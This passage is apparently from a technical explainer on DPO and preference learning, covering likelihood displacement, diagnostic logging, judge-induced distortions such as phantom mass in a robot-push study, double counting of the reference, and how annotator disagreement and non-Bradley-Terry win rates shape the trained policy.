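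A preferred response's probability can fall even when training works correctly. At the RLHF optimum, the log-ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is r(y)/β - log Z, so a preferred response loses probability whenever its score is below β log Z. Suppose three responses have equal reference probabilities and scores of 0, 1.1 and 4, with β = 1. The second is preferred to the first in 75% of comparisons, yet the optimal policy lowers its probability from 0.33 to 0.05 because the third scores much higher. Comparisons between the first two responses cannot show whether a much better third response exists.

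For long responses, the lost probability may also be tiny in absolute terms. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10^-30. Making that exact response 150,000 times less likely has no noticeable direct effect on what users see. The drop matters if similar responses also become less likely, or if bad responses become more likely in their place.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell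 similarly on test prompts.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Those labels ranked one refusal above another without directly comparing either with compliance, so the total probability of refusing depended on the optimiser. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals. Those pairs more often contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

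Displacement is also a risk in mathematics and reasoning tasks. Razin and colleagues point out that few responses to such prompts are correct, so nearly any displaced probability goes to wrong ones, and they cite several earlier papers in which DPO lowered benchmark scores. Jian and colleagues produced a small example with the question "11 × 12 = ?". From 500 samples of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they took five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most probable response. Training raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted response.

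Still, DPO has improved many chat models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following. They do not claim that the refusal result is universal. There is also little evidence that preventing the fall in the chosen responses' probability improves what a model writes. Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against improbable rejected responses, which raised the probability of the chosen ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The modified models beat their unmodified counterparts 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts.

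A falling likelihood is therefore a reason to check where the probability went, not proof of damage. The risk of damage is greatest when few answers are acceptable or when the two responses in a pair do not differ in the property the developer cares about.

### What to log during a run

The loss and the margin can be the same whether the chosen responses become more likely or both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely. A developer should therefore log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, as changes from the reference model, on both training and held-out pairs. Averages can hide a few extreme cases, so it also helps to log the share of pairs in which the chosen response has become less likely.

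The drop in a pair's combined probability, π(w) + π(l), measures how much probability has moved to responses outside the pair. This works for short answers, but for long responses the sum is too close to zero to be informative. A better measure for those is the combined probability of the two responses' tokens at the first position where they differ.

Neither quantity covers responses outside the pairs. To track those, one can sample a few hundred responses from the reference model on held-out prompts and record the log-ratios of these same responses at every checkpoint. Their average estimates -KL(π_ref ‖ π), so some decline is normal. If their log-ratios fall as fast as those of the rejected responses, as happened with the unrelated text in the Pythia run, training is suppressing much more than the responses labeled as rejected.

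For short answers, the ordinary average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the same samples gives another check, since its expected value is 1. Suppose the policy has moved 90% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million samples. A few hundred samples will almost certainly miss that response, and the average will be close to 0.1. Sampling from the policy then shows where the missing probability went.

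## Checking that win rates carry the intended probabilities

A DPO run can minimize its loss on a fully connected comparison graph and still learn the wrong distribution. The loss converts win rates into probability ratios by a fixed rule, and the judge that produced the labels may have followed a different one. Such errors are easiest to see when the responses are predictions of an event, because the correct probability of each response is then the frequency with which its outcome occurs.

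### A judge whose labels recover the true probabilities

Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, rainy or snowy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A judge receives two of these three predictions, waits a day and picks the one that came true. If neither did, the judge declares a tie and the developer discards the comparison. Prediction i wins with probability p_i and prediction j with probability p_j, so among the comparisons that remain, i wins with probability

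p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Sun beats rain in two thirds of these comparisons and beats snow in six sevenths. These win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula with log p_i as the score. If the reference is uniform and β is 1, the ratio of any two fitted probabilities is p_i/p_j by the odds formula, so the DPO optimum is exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the same correct labels would give 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, because training squares the ratios.

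When the judge compares sun with rain, the discarded ties make up 10% of the comparisons, which equals the probability of snow. A likelihood that included the ties could recover all three probabilities from this one pair, whereas DPO also needs comparisons involving snow.

### A truthful judge whose labels do not

When outcomes are complicated, a candidate rarely matches what happened exactly, so a developer might ask the judge which of two candidates came closer. Suppose that outcomes 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line and have true probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 when 1 occurs, and loses when 3 occurs, because 2 is closer to 3. Each therefore wins half the time, and the other two pairs also split evenly. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the fit gives every outcome a probability of one third, including outcome 2, which never occurs. More labels would not correct this,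 because the judge made no mistakes and the true win rates are even.

The fit can also reverse the order of the outcomes. If the true probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, candidate 2 beats each of the others 55% of the time. The fitted probabilities are then 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the least likely outcome gets the highest fitted probability. A nearest-outcome judge favours candidates that lie between the others. It agrees with the exact-match judge only in special cases, such as when all outcomes are equally far apart.

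Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used a judge of this kind to train two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model responded twice to each of 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability forecast. The preferred response was the one whose forecast was nearer to the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1. The models then trained on these pairs with DPO.

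If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% is closer to the outcome than the correct forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The labels therefore favour extreme forecasts over correct ones. Turtel and colleagues note that the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counteracts overconfidence by penalising large errors more heavily. This penalty has no effect on the labels, because squaring two distances doesn't change which is smaller.

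On 2,300 later questions, Brier scores (lower is better) fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek, while control models trained on random labels scored 0.214 and 0.212. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts with a score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. More extreme forecasts would increase both shares, though better reasoning may explain much of the gain in very accurate forecasts. The paper doesn't measure calibration, which would help to separate these explanations.

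Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score as the reward, and a forecast gets the best expected score when it equals the true probability. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes rewarding probability estimates from rewarding confidence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the best single model's forecasts on Polymarket questions differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.067, compared with 0.043 for the market's prices.

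### The robot-push experiment

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a nearest-outcome judge on a task whose true probabilities they could compute. In a simulator, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past an object that it should not touch. Each of the 12 possible outcomes combines the cube's final region (target, elsewhere on the table, or off the table), whether it dropped, and whether there was contact with the protected object. The nine outcomes with a drop or a contact count as hazards.

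The result of a push depends on friction, control delay and a small error in the stated gap, none of which is in the language model's input. For each condition (a layout with one of three pushes), the simulator ran all 80 combinations of these hidden quantities. An outcome's true probability is the share of those 80 runs that end in it.

The language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a description of the condition and gave each outcome a probability. Shi and colleagues first trained it directly on the true distributions of 399 conditions. After this training, the total probability the model gave the hazards on new layouts was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The model failed on layouts that varied the distance to the table's edge, so they left these layouts out of later experiments.

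Preference training came next, on 213 conditions that the model already predicted well. Most candidate outcomes came from the model's own predictions, mixed with 20% drawn uniformly. For each comparison, the simulator drew a real outcome and the judge picked the nearer candidate, counting a difference in region or drop as 1 and a difference in contact as 2. The loss was

-log[π(w) / (π(w) + π(l))]

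which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

Shi and colleagues use the term "phantom mass" for the probability the model gives to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. With 64 comparisons per condition, phantom mass rose from 0.8 points to 39.0 in one run and 43.1 in another. It ended between 33 and 43 points at every label budget from 16 to 1,024 comparisons per condition. Training on the exact expected labels instead of sampled ones gave 38.3 points, so sampling noise was not the cause.

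A small example shows how an outcome that never occurs can gain so much. Suppose a push ends on target without contact 80% of the time and on target with contact the other 20%. The outcome "elsewhere on the table, no contact" never occurs, but it differs from the usual result by 1, while the contact outcome differs from the usual result by 2. The outcome that never occurs therefore beats the contact outcome in 80% of comparisons.

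Preference training made this model less confident. The entropy of its predictions rose from 0.54 nats to about 1.43, compared with a true value of 0.53. A Bradley-Terry loss therefore does not necessarily cause the overconfidence that other researchers have measured after preference training. The model still gave the highest probability to the truly most likely outcome in about 94% of conditions, almost as often as before, so checking only its top answer would not have revealed the change.

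The same comparisons did not cause this damage when the loss used the judge's rule. The judge-aware likelihood of a label is the total probability the model gives to the outcomes that would have led the judge to give that label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood. In the example with outcomes 1, 2 and 3, candidate 1 beats candidate 2 only if outcome 1 occurs, so a win rate of 50% means that p₁ is 0.5. Likewise, p₃ is 0.5, so p₂ is 0. In the robot experiment, phantom mass stayed at 0.5 and 0.6 points. Because this method requires the judge's exact rule, Shi and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy.

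The minimiser of the Bradley-Terry loss, computed before training began, had an average phantom mass of 37.9 points. Measured by the share of probability one would have to move, the trained model was 15 points from this minimiser with 16 comparisons per condition and under 9 with 1,024, but at least 34 points from the true distribution. The minimiser also predicted the trained model better than an equally large blurring of the original predictions did, so it identified which outcomes would gain probability, not only how much probability would move. The effect of a single training step was so noisy that predictions of it were not much better than assuming no change.

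### What the distortion cost

To measure the effect on decisions, Shi and colleagues let the model carry out a push only if its predicted hazard probability was at most 23%, a threshold chosen for the model before preference training. After preference training, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, and never wrongly allowed one. With utility defined as the probability of success minus three times the probability of a hazard, its average utility per decision was 3.2 points lower than that of the model trained with the judge-aware likelihood. On conditions that neither model had trained on, the gap was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

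Choosing a new threshold removed the loss in utility, but doing so requires the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, the distorted model did 5 to 6 points better with this number of labels, because its inflated hazard estimates worked as a safety margin. That advantage did not persist with 1,024 comparisons.

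Four of the 12 outcomes are physically impossible, since they combine a drop below the table top with a final position on the table. All four count as hazards, and together they received about half of the phantom mass. After these outcomes were removed and the models retrained, phantom mass still averaged 29 points higher than under the judge-aware likelihood across six runs. But the loss in utility fell to 0.6 points, and the runs varied enough that the true loss could be zero. The evidence that the distribution is distorted is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this distortion lowers utility.

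A finer grid of 252 combinations reduced phantom mass to 34.0 and 36.9 points, which suggests that some of the outcomes missing from the original grid were just rare. With other ways of drawing the candidates, it was between 34.6 and 41.1 points. Shi and colleagues describe the study as an existence result for one small model, one simulated task described in text and one judge, with only two runs in most settings.

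They did not train with an informative reference, as ordinary DPO does, so their result may not fully apply to ordinary DPO. If b is the distribution that minimises their loss, the DPO optimum with a reference is proportional to π_ref × b^(1/β). An outcome with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, so an accurate reference would prevent most of the phantom mass, but it would not keep the other ratios correct. With a correct reference of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 in the example on a line, the middle outcome ends at 0.12 if β = 1 and at 0.45 if β = 0.1. A learned reference also gives impossible outcomes a little probability, which a small β can multiply.

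### Preference learning as density estimation

Few annotators compare responses with an observed outcome. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proposes another way to connect labels to probabilities. It assumes that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers A to B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)), which psychologists call the Luce choice rule. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores log p*. If every pair has a positive chance of being compared, a reward model fitted to unlimited labels therefore recovers log p* up to an additive constant. Training the reward model thus amounts to density estimation, which means inferring a distribution from data that depend on it.

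In a simulation with numbers between -10 and 10 in place of responses, p* had two peaks of different widths. A small network trained on 32,768 comparisons reproduced both peaks.

The simulated annotator chose according to p*. But exponentiating and normalising any Bradley-Terry scores gives such a distribution, so its existence for human labels is not evidence that a model should answer with those frequencies.

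The Luce rule can also produce a strong preference for short texts. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as the p* of a simulated annotator. Under the Luce rule, this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, even though the model almost never generates short ones. The same length effect skews the reference odds. Real annotators tend to favour slightly longer responses, so Dumoulin and colleagues propose replacing p*(y) with p*(y)^(1/length) in the choice rule.

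This variant belongs to a family of rules in which the log-odds of preferring A to B are Ω(A) - Ω(B), with

Ω(y) = f(y) log p(y) + g(y), where f(y) > 0

The Luce rule corresponds to f = 1 and g = 0, and DPO to f = β and g = -β log π_ref(y). Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the fitted policy equals p* if the same f and g describe both the annotator's choices and the loss. So DPO recovers p* from annotators who judge how much a response's probability should increase relative to the reference model, but not generally from annotators who follow the Luce rule.

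### Counting the reference twice

If annotators follow the Luce rule and the developer uses DPO, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p*(y)^(1/β)

Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this formula in simulations with β at 1, 4 and 16. Now suppose that the reference is already perfect, so π_ref and p* both equal the intended distribution p. Training should change nothing, but the formula gives

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

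Here training counts the same information twice, once in the reference model and once in the labels, so the trained model is overconfident even though both are correct. Suppose there are two responses and one has probability p = 0.70. With β = 1, training raises that probability to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. With β = 0.1, the exponent rises from 2 to 11 and the probability becomes 0.9999.

Sampling at temperature T makes the probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1/T), so a temperature of 1 + 1/β restores p (2 for β = 1, 11 for β = 0.1). This correction is exact for single-token answers. For longer answers, the temperature has to be applied to whole responses, but ordinary samplers apply it to each token. Suppose that p gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "b c" and "b d" 0.25 each. Double counting at β = 1 changes these to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Applying temperature 2 to each token then gives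 "a" a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.5, because the sampler normalises the first token's probabilities without accounting for how many continuations "b" has.

The loss itself can also remove the double counting. With f = 1/α and g = (1 - 1/α) log π_ref, the optimum for annotators who follow the Luce rule becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 - α) × p*(y)^α

The exponents sum to one, so a reference that already matches the annotators' distribution is unchanged. α takes the place of 1/β in DPO. For α between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted compromise between the reference and the annotators, but this range corresponds to a β of at least 1. At the common setting of β = 0.1, avoiding double counting would require raising the reference to the power -9.

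Even a slight tendency for human labels to favour familiar text can affect the trained model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour such text, which they call typicality bias, and that this is a basic cause of the loss of diversity after preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators favour responses to which base models assign high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward would still include this preference, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

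If annotators' scores equal the quality of a response plus a × log π_ref(y), the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + a/β. With a = 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under the reference as another of equal quality wins 56% of the comparisons between them, a bias that would be hard to notice in a dataset. But at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so training makes the first response 100 times as probable as the second. A developer can test for the bias by collecting labels on pairs of equal quality and checking whether the response with the higher reference probability wins more than half the time.

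### Labels that encode a change

The formula can also be solved for the labels. To end at a target distribution π*, DPO needs the odds that response i beats response j to equal

[(π*(i)/π_ref(i)) / (π*(j)/π_ref(j))]^β

The table applies this to two possible responses, with a target of 0.70 for one of them.

| Reference probability | Win rate needed at β = 1 | Win rate needed at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
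| 0.50 | 70% | 52.1% |
| 0.60 | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 36.8% | 48.7% |

If the reference gives the response more than its target probability of 70%, annotators have to prefer the other response, even though this one should remain the more likely of the two. At β = 0.1, all the required win rates are close to 50%. Distinguishing 52.1% from 50% takes more than 2,000 labels on the pair, and people who see a difference in quality would usually prefer the better response by a much wider margin.

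In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) define the differential information distribution from π_ref to π* as the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), normalized to sum to one over all responses. If the preference odds equal the odds under this distribution raised to the power β, DPO recovers π*. They prove that, under this condition, β log(π/π_ref) is the only form of reward, up to a constant, that recovers π*.

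In their synthetic experiment, the labels were constructed to meet the condition exactly. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four alternative losses, SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real labels meet the condition.

Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, with β between 0.02 and 0.2. They compared DPO with a version that omits the reference and so treats the labels as describing the target directly. DPO's responses received higher scores from a separate reward model, and they conclude that the labels in these datasets are better understood as describing a change from the reference. The test seems too indirect to support this, because DPO also keeps the reference's information about sensible text, which could improve the scores even if the labels repeated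 what the reference already contained.

The same paper links the entropy of the differential information distribution to the falling likelihood of preferred responses. It argues that when this distribution has higher entropy than the reference, the policy spreads out, and responses that were very likely lose probability. On UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy was 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference, and the preferred responses became less likely. A variant of DPO that forces their likelihood up usually scored lower on general instruction following but higher on question-answering benchmarks.

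The benchmark results are interesting, but the entropy comparison is a weak explanation for them. If a policy is identical to its reference, the ratio of their probabilities is one for every string, so the differential information distribution is uniform and has the highest possible entropy, even though the policy hasn't spread out any probability. The comparison can also fail in the opposite direction. Changing a reference with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 into a uniform policy spreads the probability as widely as possible, but the differential information distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats, below the reference's 0.95. Won and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative argument, not a proof.

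### Winners and losers from separate sources

Many preference pairs involve no judge at all. A developer may take the preferred response from one source, such as a stronger model, and the rejected response from another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the labels mean in this case. Let p₊ be the distribution of the winners and p₋ that of the losers, and suppose that the developer draws from them independently for each prompt. The pair {i, j} appears with i as the winner with probability p₊(i)p₋(j), and with j as the winner with probability p₊(j)p₋(i). The odds in favour of i are therefore

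[p₊(i)/p₋(i)] / [p₊(j)/p₋(j)]

This fits the Bradley-Terry model with scores r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), whatever the two distributions are. A high score means a response is more common among the winners than among the losers. A bad response that is equally common in both groups gets a score of zero.

Inserting these scores into the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^(1/β)

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the reference cancels and the DPO policy equals p₊, the distribution of the preferred responses. With a smaller β, the policy overshoots p₊. For example, if p₊ gives an answer 70% of the time and the reference gives it 50% of the time, a policy trained with β = 0.1 gives it 99.98% of the time.

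The formula also explains a result in Won and colleagues about how to generate rejected responses. The result applies when the preferred responses come from the reference, as they roughly do after supervised fine-tuning on them. To reach a target π*, the developer should draw the rejected responses from a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β. The ratio between this distribution and the reference determines the scores that move the policy to π*. Using this method directly requires knowing π*, which the developer is trying to learn.

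Counting how often each response wins and loses can give the wrong odds if the winner and loser in a pair are not independent, so it cannot replace looking at the pairs. If every pair contains A and B, and A wins 75% of the time, then A makes up 75% of the winners and 25% of the losers. If winners and losers were drawn independently in these proportions, the odds of A beating B would be 9 to 1, but the actual odds are 3 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues warn in particular about datasets in which someone produced the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then strongly dependent and Bradley-Terry may not describe the result. Dependence alone does not rule out Bradley-Terry, since any win rates that fit it could also have come from some pair of independent sources.

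### Win rates that no scores can reproduce

Training still produces scores when the win rates do not follow Bradley-Terry. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence from the true win rates to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The fit is therefore a projection that gives the Bradley-Terry win rates closest to the true ones by this measure.

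Suppose the forecasting judge compares forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% for an event that has a 70% chance. The higher forecast wins whenever the event occurs, so it wins 70% of the time in all three pairs. But if the two neighbouring pairs have a win rate of 70%, Bradley-Terry requires 84% for the outer pair, 90% against 50%. When all three pairs are equally frequent, the best fit gives 64% for the neighbouring pairs and 76% for the outer pair. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the language model then produces the three forecasts with probabilities 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. If the developer never compares 50% with 90%, the remaining win rates fit exactly and the probabilities become 0.11, 0.27 and 0.62.

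The choice of pairs thus affects the fitted distribution even with unlimited labels and a connected comparison graph. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is unique for a given table of win rates, a fixed reference and a fixed sampling distribution that covers every response. Changing the sampling distribution can change that optimum, but only when the win rates don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

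Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on 16 items with two simulated sets of preferences. They constructed both sets to have the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same values for both sets. The average error in the win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other set.

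A developer can look for this problem by collecting repeated labels on all three pairs within some sets of three responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal the log-odds of A over C. If the labels clearly violate this equality, the fitted distribution depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Passing the test is much less informative. In the example with true probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, the nearest-outcome judge's win rates satisfy the equality exactly, but the fit gives the highest probability to the least likely outcome.

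## Interpreting disagreement among annotators

The Bradley-Terry model turns a 60-40 vote into a score difference of 0.41, whatever caused the split. Here are three populations that would each prefer response A to response B in 60% of comparisons:

- **Two camps:** 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B.
- **Random choice:** everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it with probability 0.6 each time.
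- **Forced choice:** 20% of people always prefer A. The other 80% find the responses equally good and flip a coin, because the form requires an answer.

| Population | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would abstain | A's probability after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two camps | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Random choice | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% | 98.3% |
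| Forced choice | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% | 98.3% |

The last column assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability. DPO produces the same policy in all three cases because anonymous labels reveal only the first two columns of percentages. That policy does no harm in the forced-choice case, since nobody prefers B, but with two camps, 40% of users would almost always get the response they consider worse.

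### What anonymous labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such labels leave undetermined. For one annotator and one pair, let m be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let a be the probability of having no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m, is the overall preference for A.
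- τ, the variance of m between annotators, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a, is the hidden indifference.

If annotators without a preference flip a fair coin, A receives a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels. A 60-40 vote therefore fixes μ at 0.2 but does not determine τ or α, although some values of both are impossible. Each annotator's |m| is at most 1 - a, and averaging over annotators gives the first bound below. Since m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 - a, the average of m², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 - α, which gives the second bound.

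α ≤ 1 - |μ| and τ ≤ 1 - α - μ²

The theorem also shows that every point in this region corresponds to some possible population, so anonymous labels can't narrow it further. For a 60-40 vote, α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ anything up to 0.96 - α. The three populations in the table lie at corners of the region, with τ at 0.96, 0 and 0.16. The region is much smaller for a 95-5 vote, with α at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19 - α.

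Repeated labels identify τ. If one annotator's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable views, then

τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree - rate at which one person gives different answers)

For the two camps, this is 2 × (0.48 - 0) = 0.96. If annotators can abstain, the share who do so gives α directly. Neither kind of data can replace the other, because abstentions don't distinguish two camps from random choice, and repeats don't distinguish random choice from a population in which everyone is indifferent 80% of the time and otherwise prefers A.

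If 100 annotators each label a pair twice, the standard error of τ is at most about 0.1 for a close vote, which is small enough to distinguish two camps from random choice or forced choice. Random choice and forced choice differ by only 0.16 in τ, so telling them apart reliably would take about 400 annotators, or an abstain option. Collecting that many repeat labels for every pair would be expensive, but a developer who only needs a dataset's average τ could draw a random sample of pairs and collect three labels on each, two from one annotator and one from another.

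These results depend on how annotators behave. Annotators who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes persistent disagreement look larger than it is. If indifferent annotators tend to pick the longer response instead of flipping a fair coin, the labels don't determine even μ. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They also caution that a high τ may not reflect different values, because annotators who interpret the instructions differently would also produce one.

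### Using abstentions

A developer who adds an abstain option must also decide how to handle abstentions. In the forced-choice population, discarding them would leave only labels for A, so A's observed win rate would be 100% and the DPO margin would grow without limit, even though 80% of people had no preference. Counting each abstention as half a win for each response restores the 60-40 split.

Annotators can also abstain because they are conflicted rather than indifferent. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person whose priorities can conflict. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers is not indifferent, but may still have no settled answer. In simulations, forcing such people to choose sometimes made the learned preferences much less accurate. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced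 the number of questions needed, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

Flanigan and Si identify another limit that an abstain option doesn't remove. A comparison within a single case may not reveal priorities about a decision rule as a whole, such as not placing harm disproportionately on one group. Preferences about an output distribution are often of this kind. A person who wants a chatbot to suggest varied cat names can't express that by choosing between "Luna" and "Milo".

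### Recovering types of annotator

Repeats and abstentions describe the disagreement on one pair. To serve groups with different preferences, a developer also needs to know what each group prefers on other pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies when a developer can learn this. It assumes that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that each annotator has their own vector of weights, b. The aim is to recover the distribution of b in the population.

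Suppose that half of the annotators have weights b and the other half have the opposite weights, -b. If two responses differ in their features by d, the share of labels for the first is

½ σ(b · d) + ½ σ(-b · d) = ½

If two equally large camps of annotators have opposite preferences of equal strength, their labels split evenly on every pair, however strong those preferences are. Annotators who are indifferent to everything produce the same even split, so the labels can't distinguish the two cases, even with an unlimited number of annotators.

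Asking each person to choose among three responses distinguishes annotators who disagree from annotators who are indifferent. Suppose bluntness is the only feature, three responses score -1, 0 and 1 on it, and half the annotators give it a weight of 2 while the other half give it -2. Each group chooses the extreme it prefers 87% of the time, the middle response 12% and the opposite extreme 2%. Together they choose the three responses 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time.

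Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that having each person choose once among three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of the weights people give to different features. The theorem requires infinitely many annotators, sufficient variation in the features, and choices that follow the multi-option version of Bradley-Terry for each person's weights. The result also assumes that reward is linear in known features, which is the hardest assumption to meet for a language model because nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to people.

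The proof of the negative result also covers only annotators who give one binary label each. If each person labeled the same pair twice, the labels would show that the opposed camps exist, because members of each camp would agree with themselves more often than with others. The labels would not necessarily reveal the full distribution of weights.

Three-way choices help only if the model fitted to them allows for different types of people. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) fitted a standard reward model to choices from lists with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's responses, the reward model gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's. For example, if 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and split evenly among its three responses, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 response gets the remaining 30%.

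Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO for training on data from several types of annotators. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training one policy per type on labels weighted by those probabilities. The estimates combine all of an annotator's labels, so the dataset has to record which labels came from the same annotator.

### Camps whose combined preferences fit no scores

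Even if every person ranks the responses consistently, the combined win rates may not fit any set of scores. Suppose that A is a short answer, B a detailed one and C a long-winded one, and that annotators rank them as follows:

- 55% prefer A to B and B to C.
- 40% prefer B to C and C to A.
- 5% prefer C to B and B to A.

A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 55%, while B beats C in 95%. If each response had a score r, the log-odds around the triangle would have to cancel:

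(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0

The actual log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 2.94 for B over C and -0.20 for C over A, which sum to 2.94. As with the forecasting judge in the previous section, DPO can then only fit the closest Bradley-Terry win rates, which depend on how often each pair appears. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policies are:

| Pairs in the dataset, equally often | A | B | C |
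| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-B, B-C and A-C | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.138 |
| A-B and B-C | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.023 |
| A-B and A-C | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| A-C and B-C | 0.058 | 0.895 | 0.047 |

The annotators are the same in every row and each dataset connects all three responses, yet A's probability ranges from 6% to 54%. In the third row, B and C are equally likely even though 95% of people prefer B. At β = 0.1, the policy in the first row gives B a probability of 98.8%, while the policy in the second row gives A a probability of 88%.

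Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from being explained by any assignment of scores to responses. Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average squared sum of log-odds around triangles of randomly drawn responses, and it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. They prove that, for a sufficiently flexible score-based policy, the smallest achievable gap between its expected loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve is at most about 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all true and fitted win rates lie strictly between δ and 1 - δ, the gap is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, and a larger network can't remove it.

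In the example, the best average DPO loss over the three pairs is 0.595, compared with 0.525 for a predictor that can give each pair its own win rate. The theoretical bounds on the gap between these losses are quite loose here. If responses are drawn independently and uniformly, the gap is 0.047, and the bounds are 0.0008 and 0.080.

A higher loss doesn't show how much worse the policy is. Wills and colleagues also use contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the other response, from its level in the reference model. In the first row of the table, the policy scores 65.0%, while one that favoured A over B and B over C would score 68.3%. That second policy would agree with every majority, so the majorities are consistent, and DPO misses it because of how it combines the comparisons.

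### How sampling changes the winner

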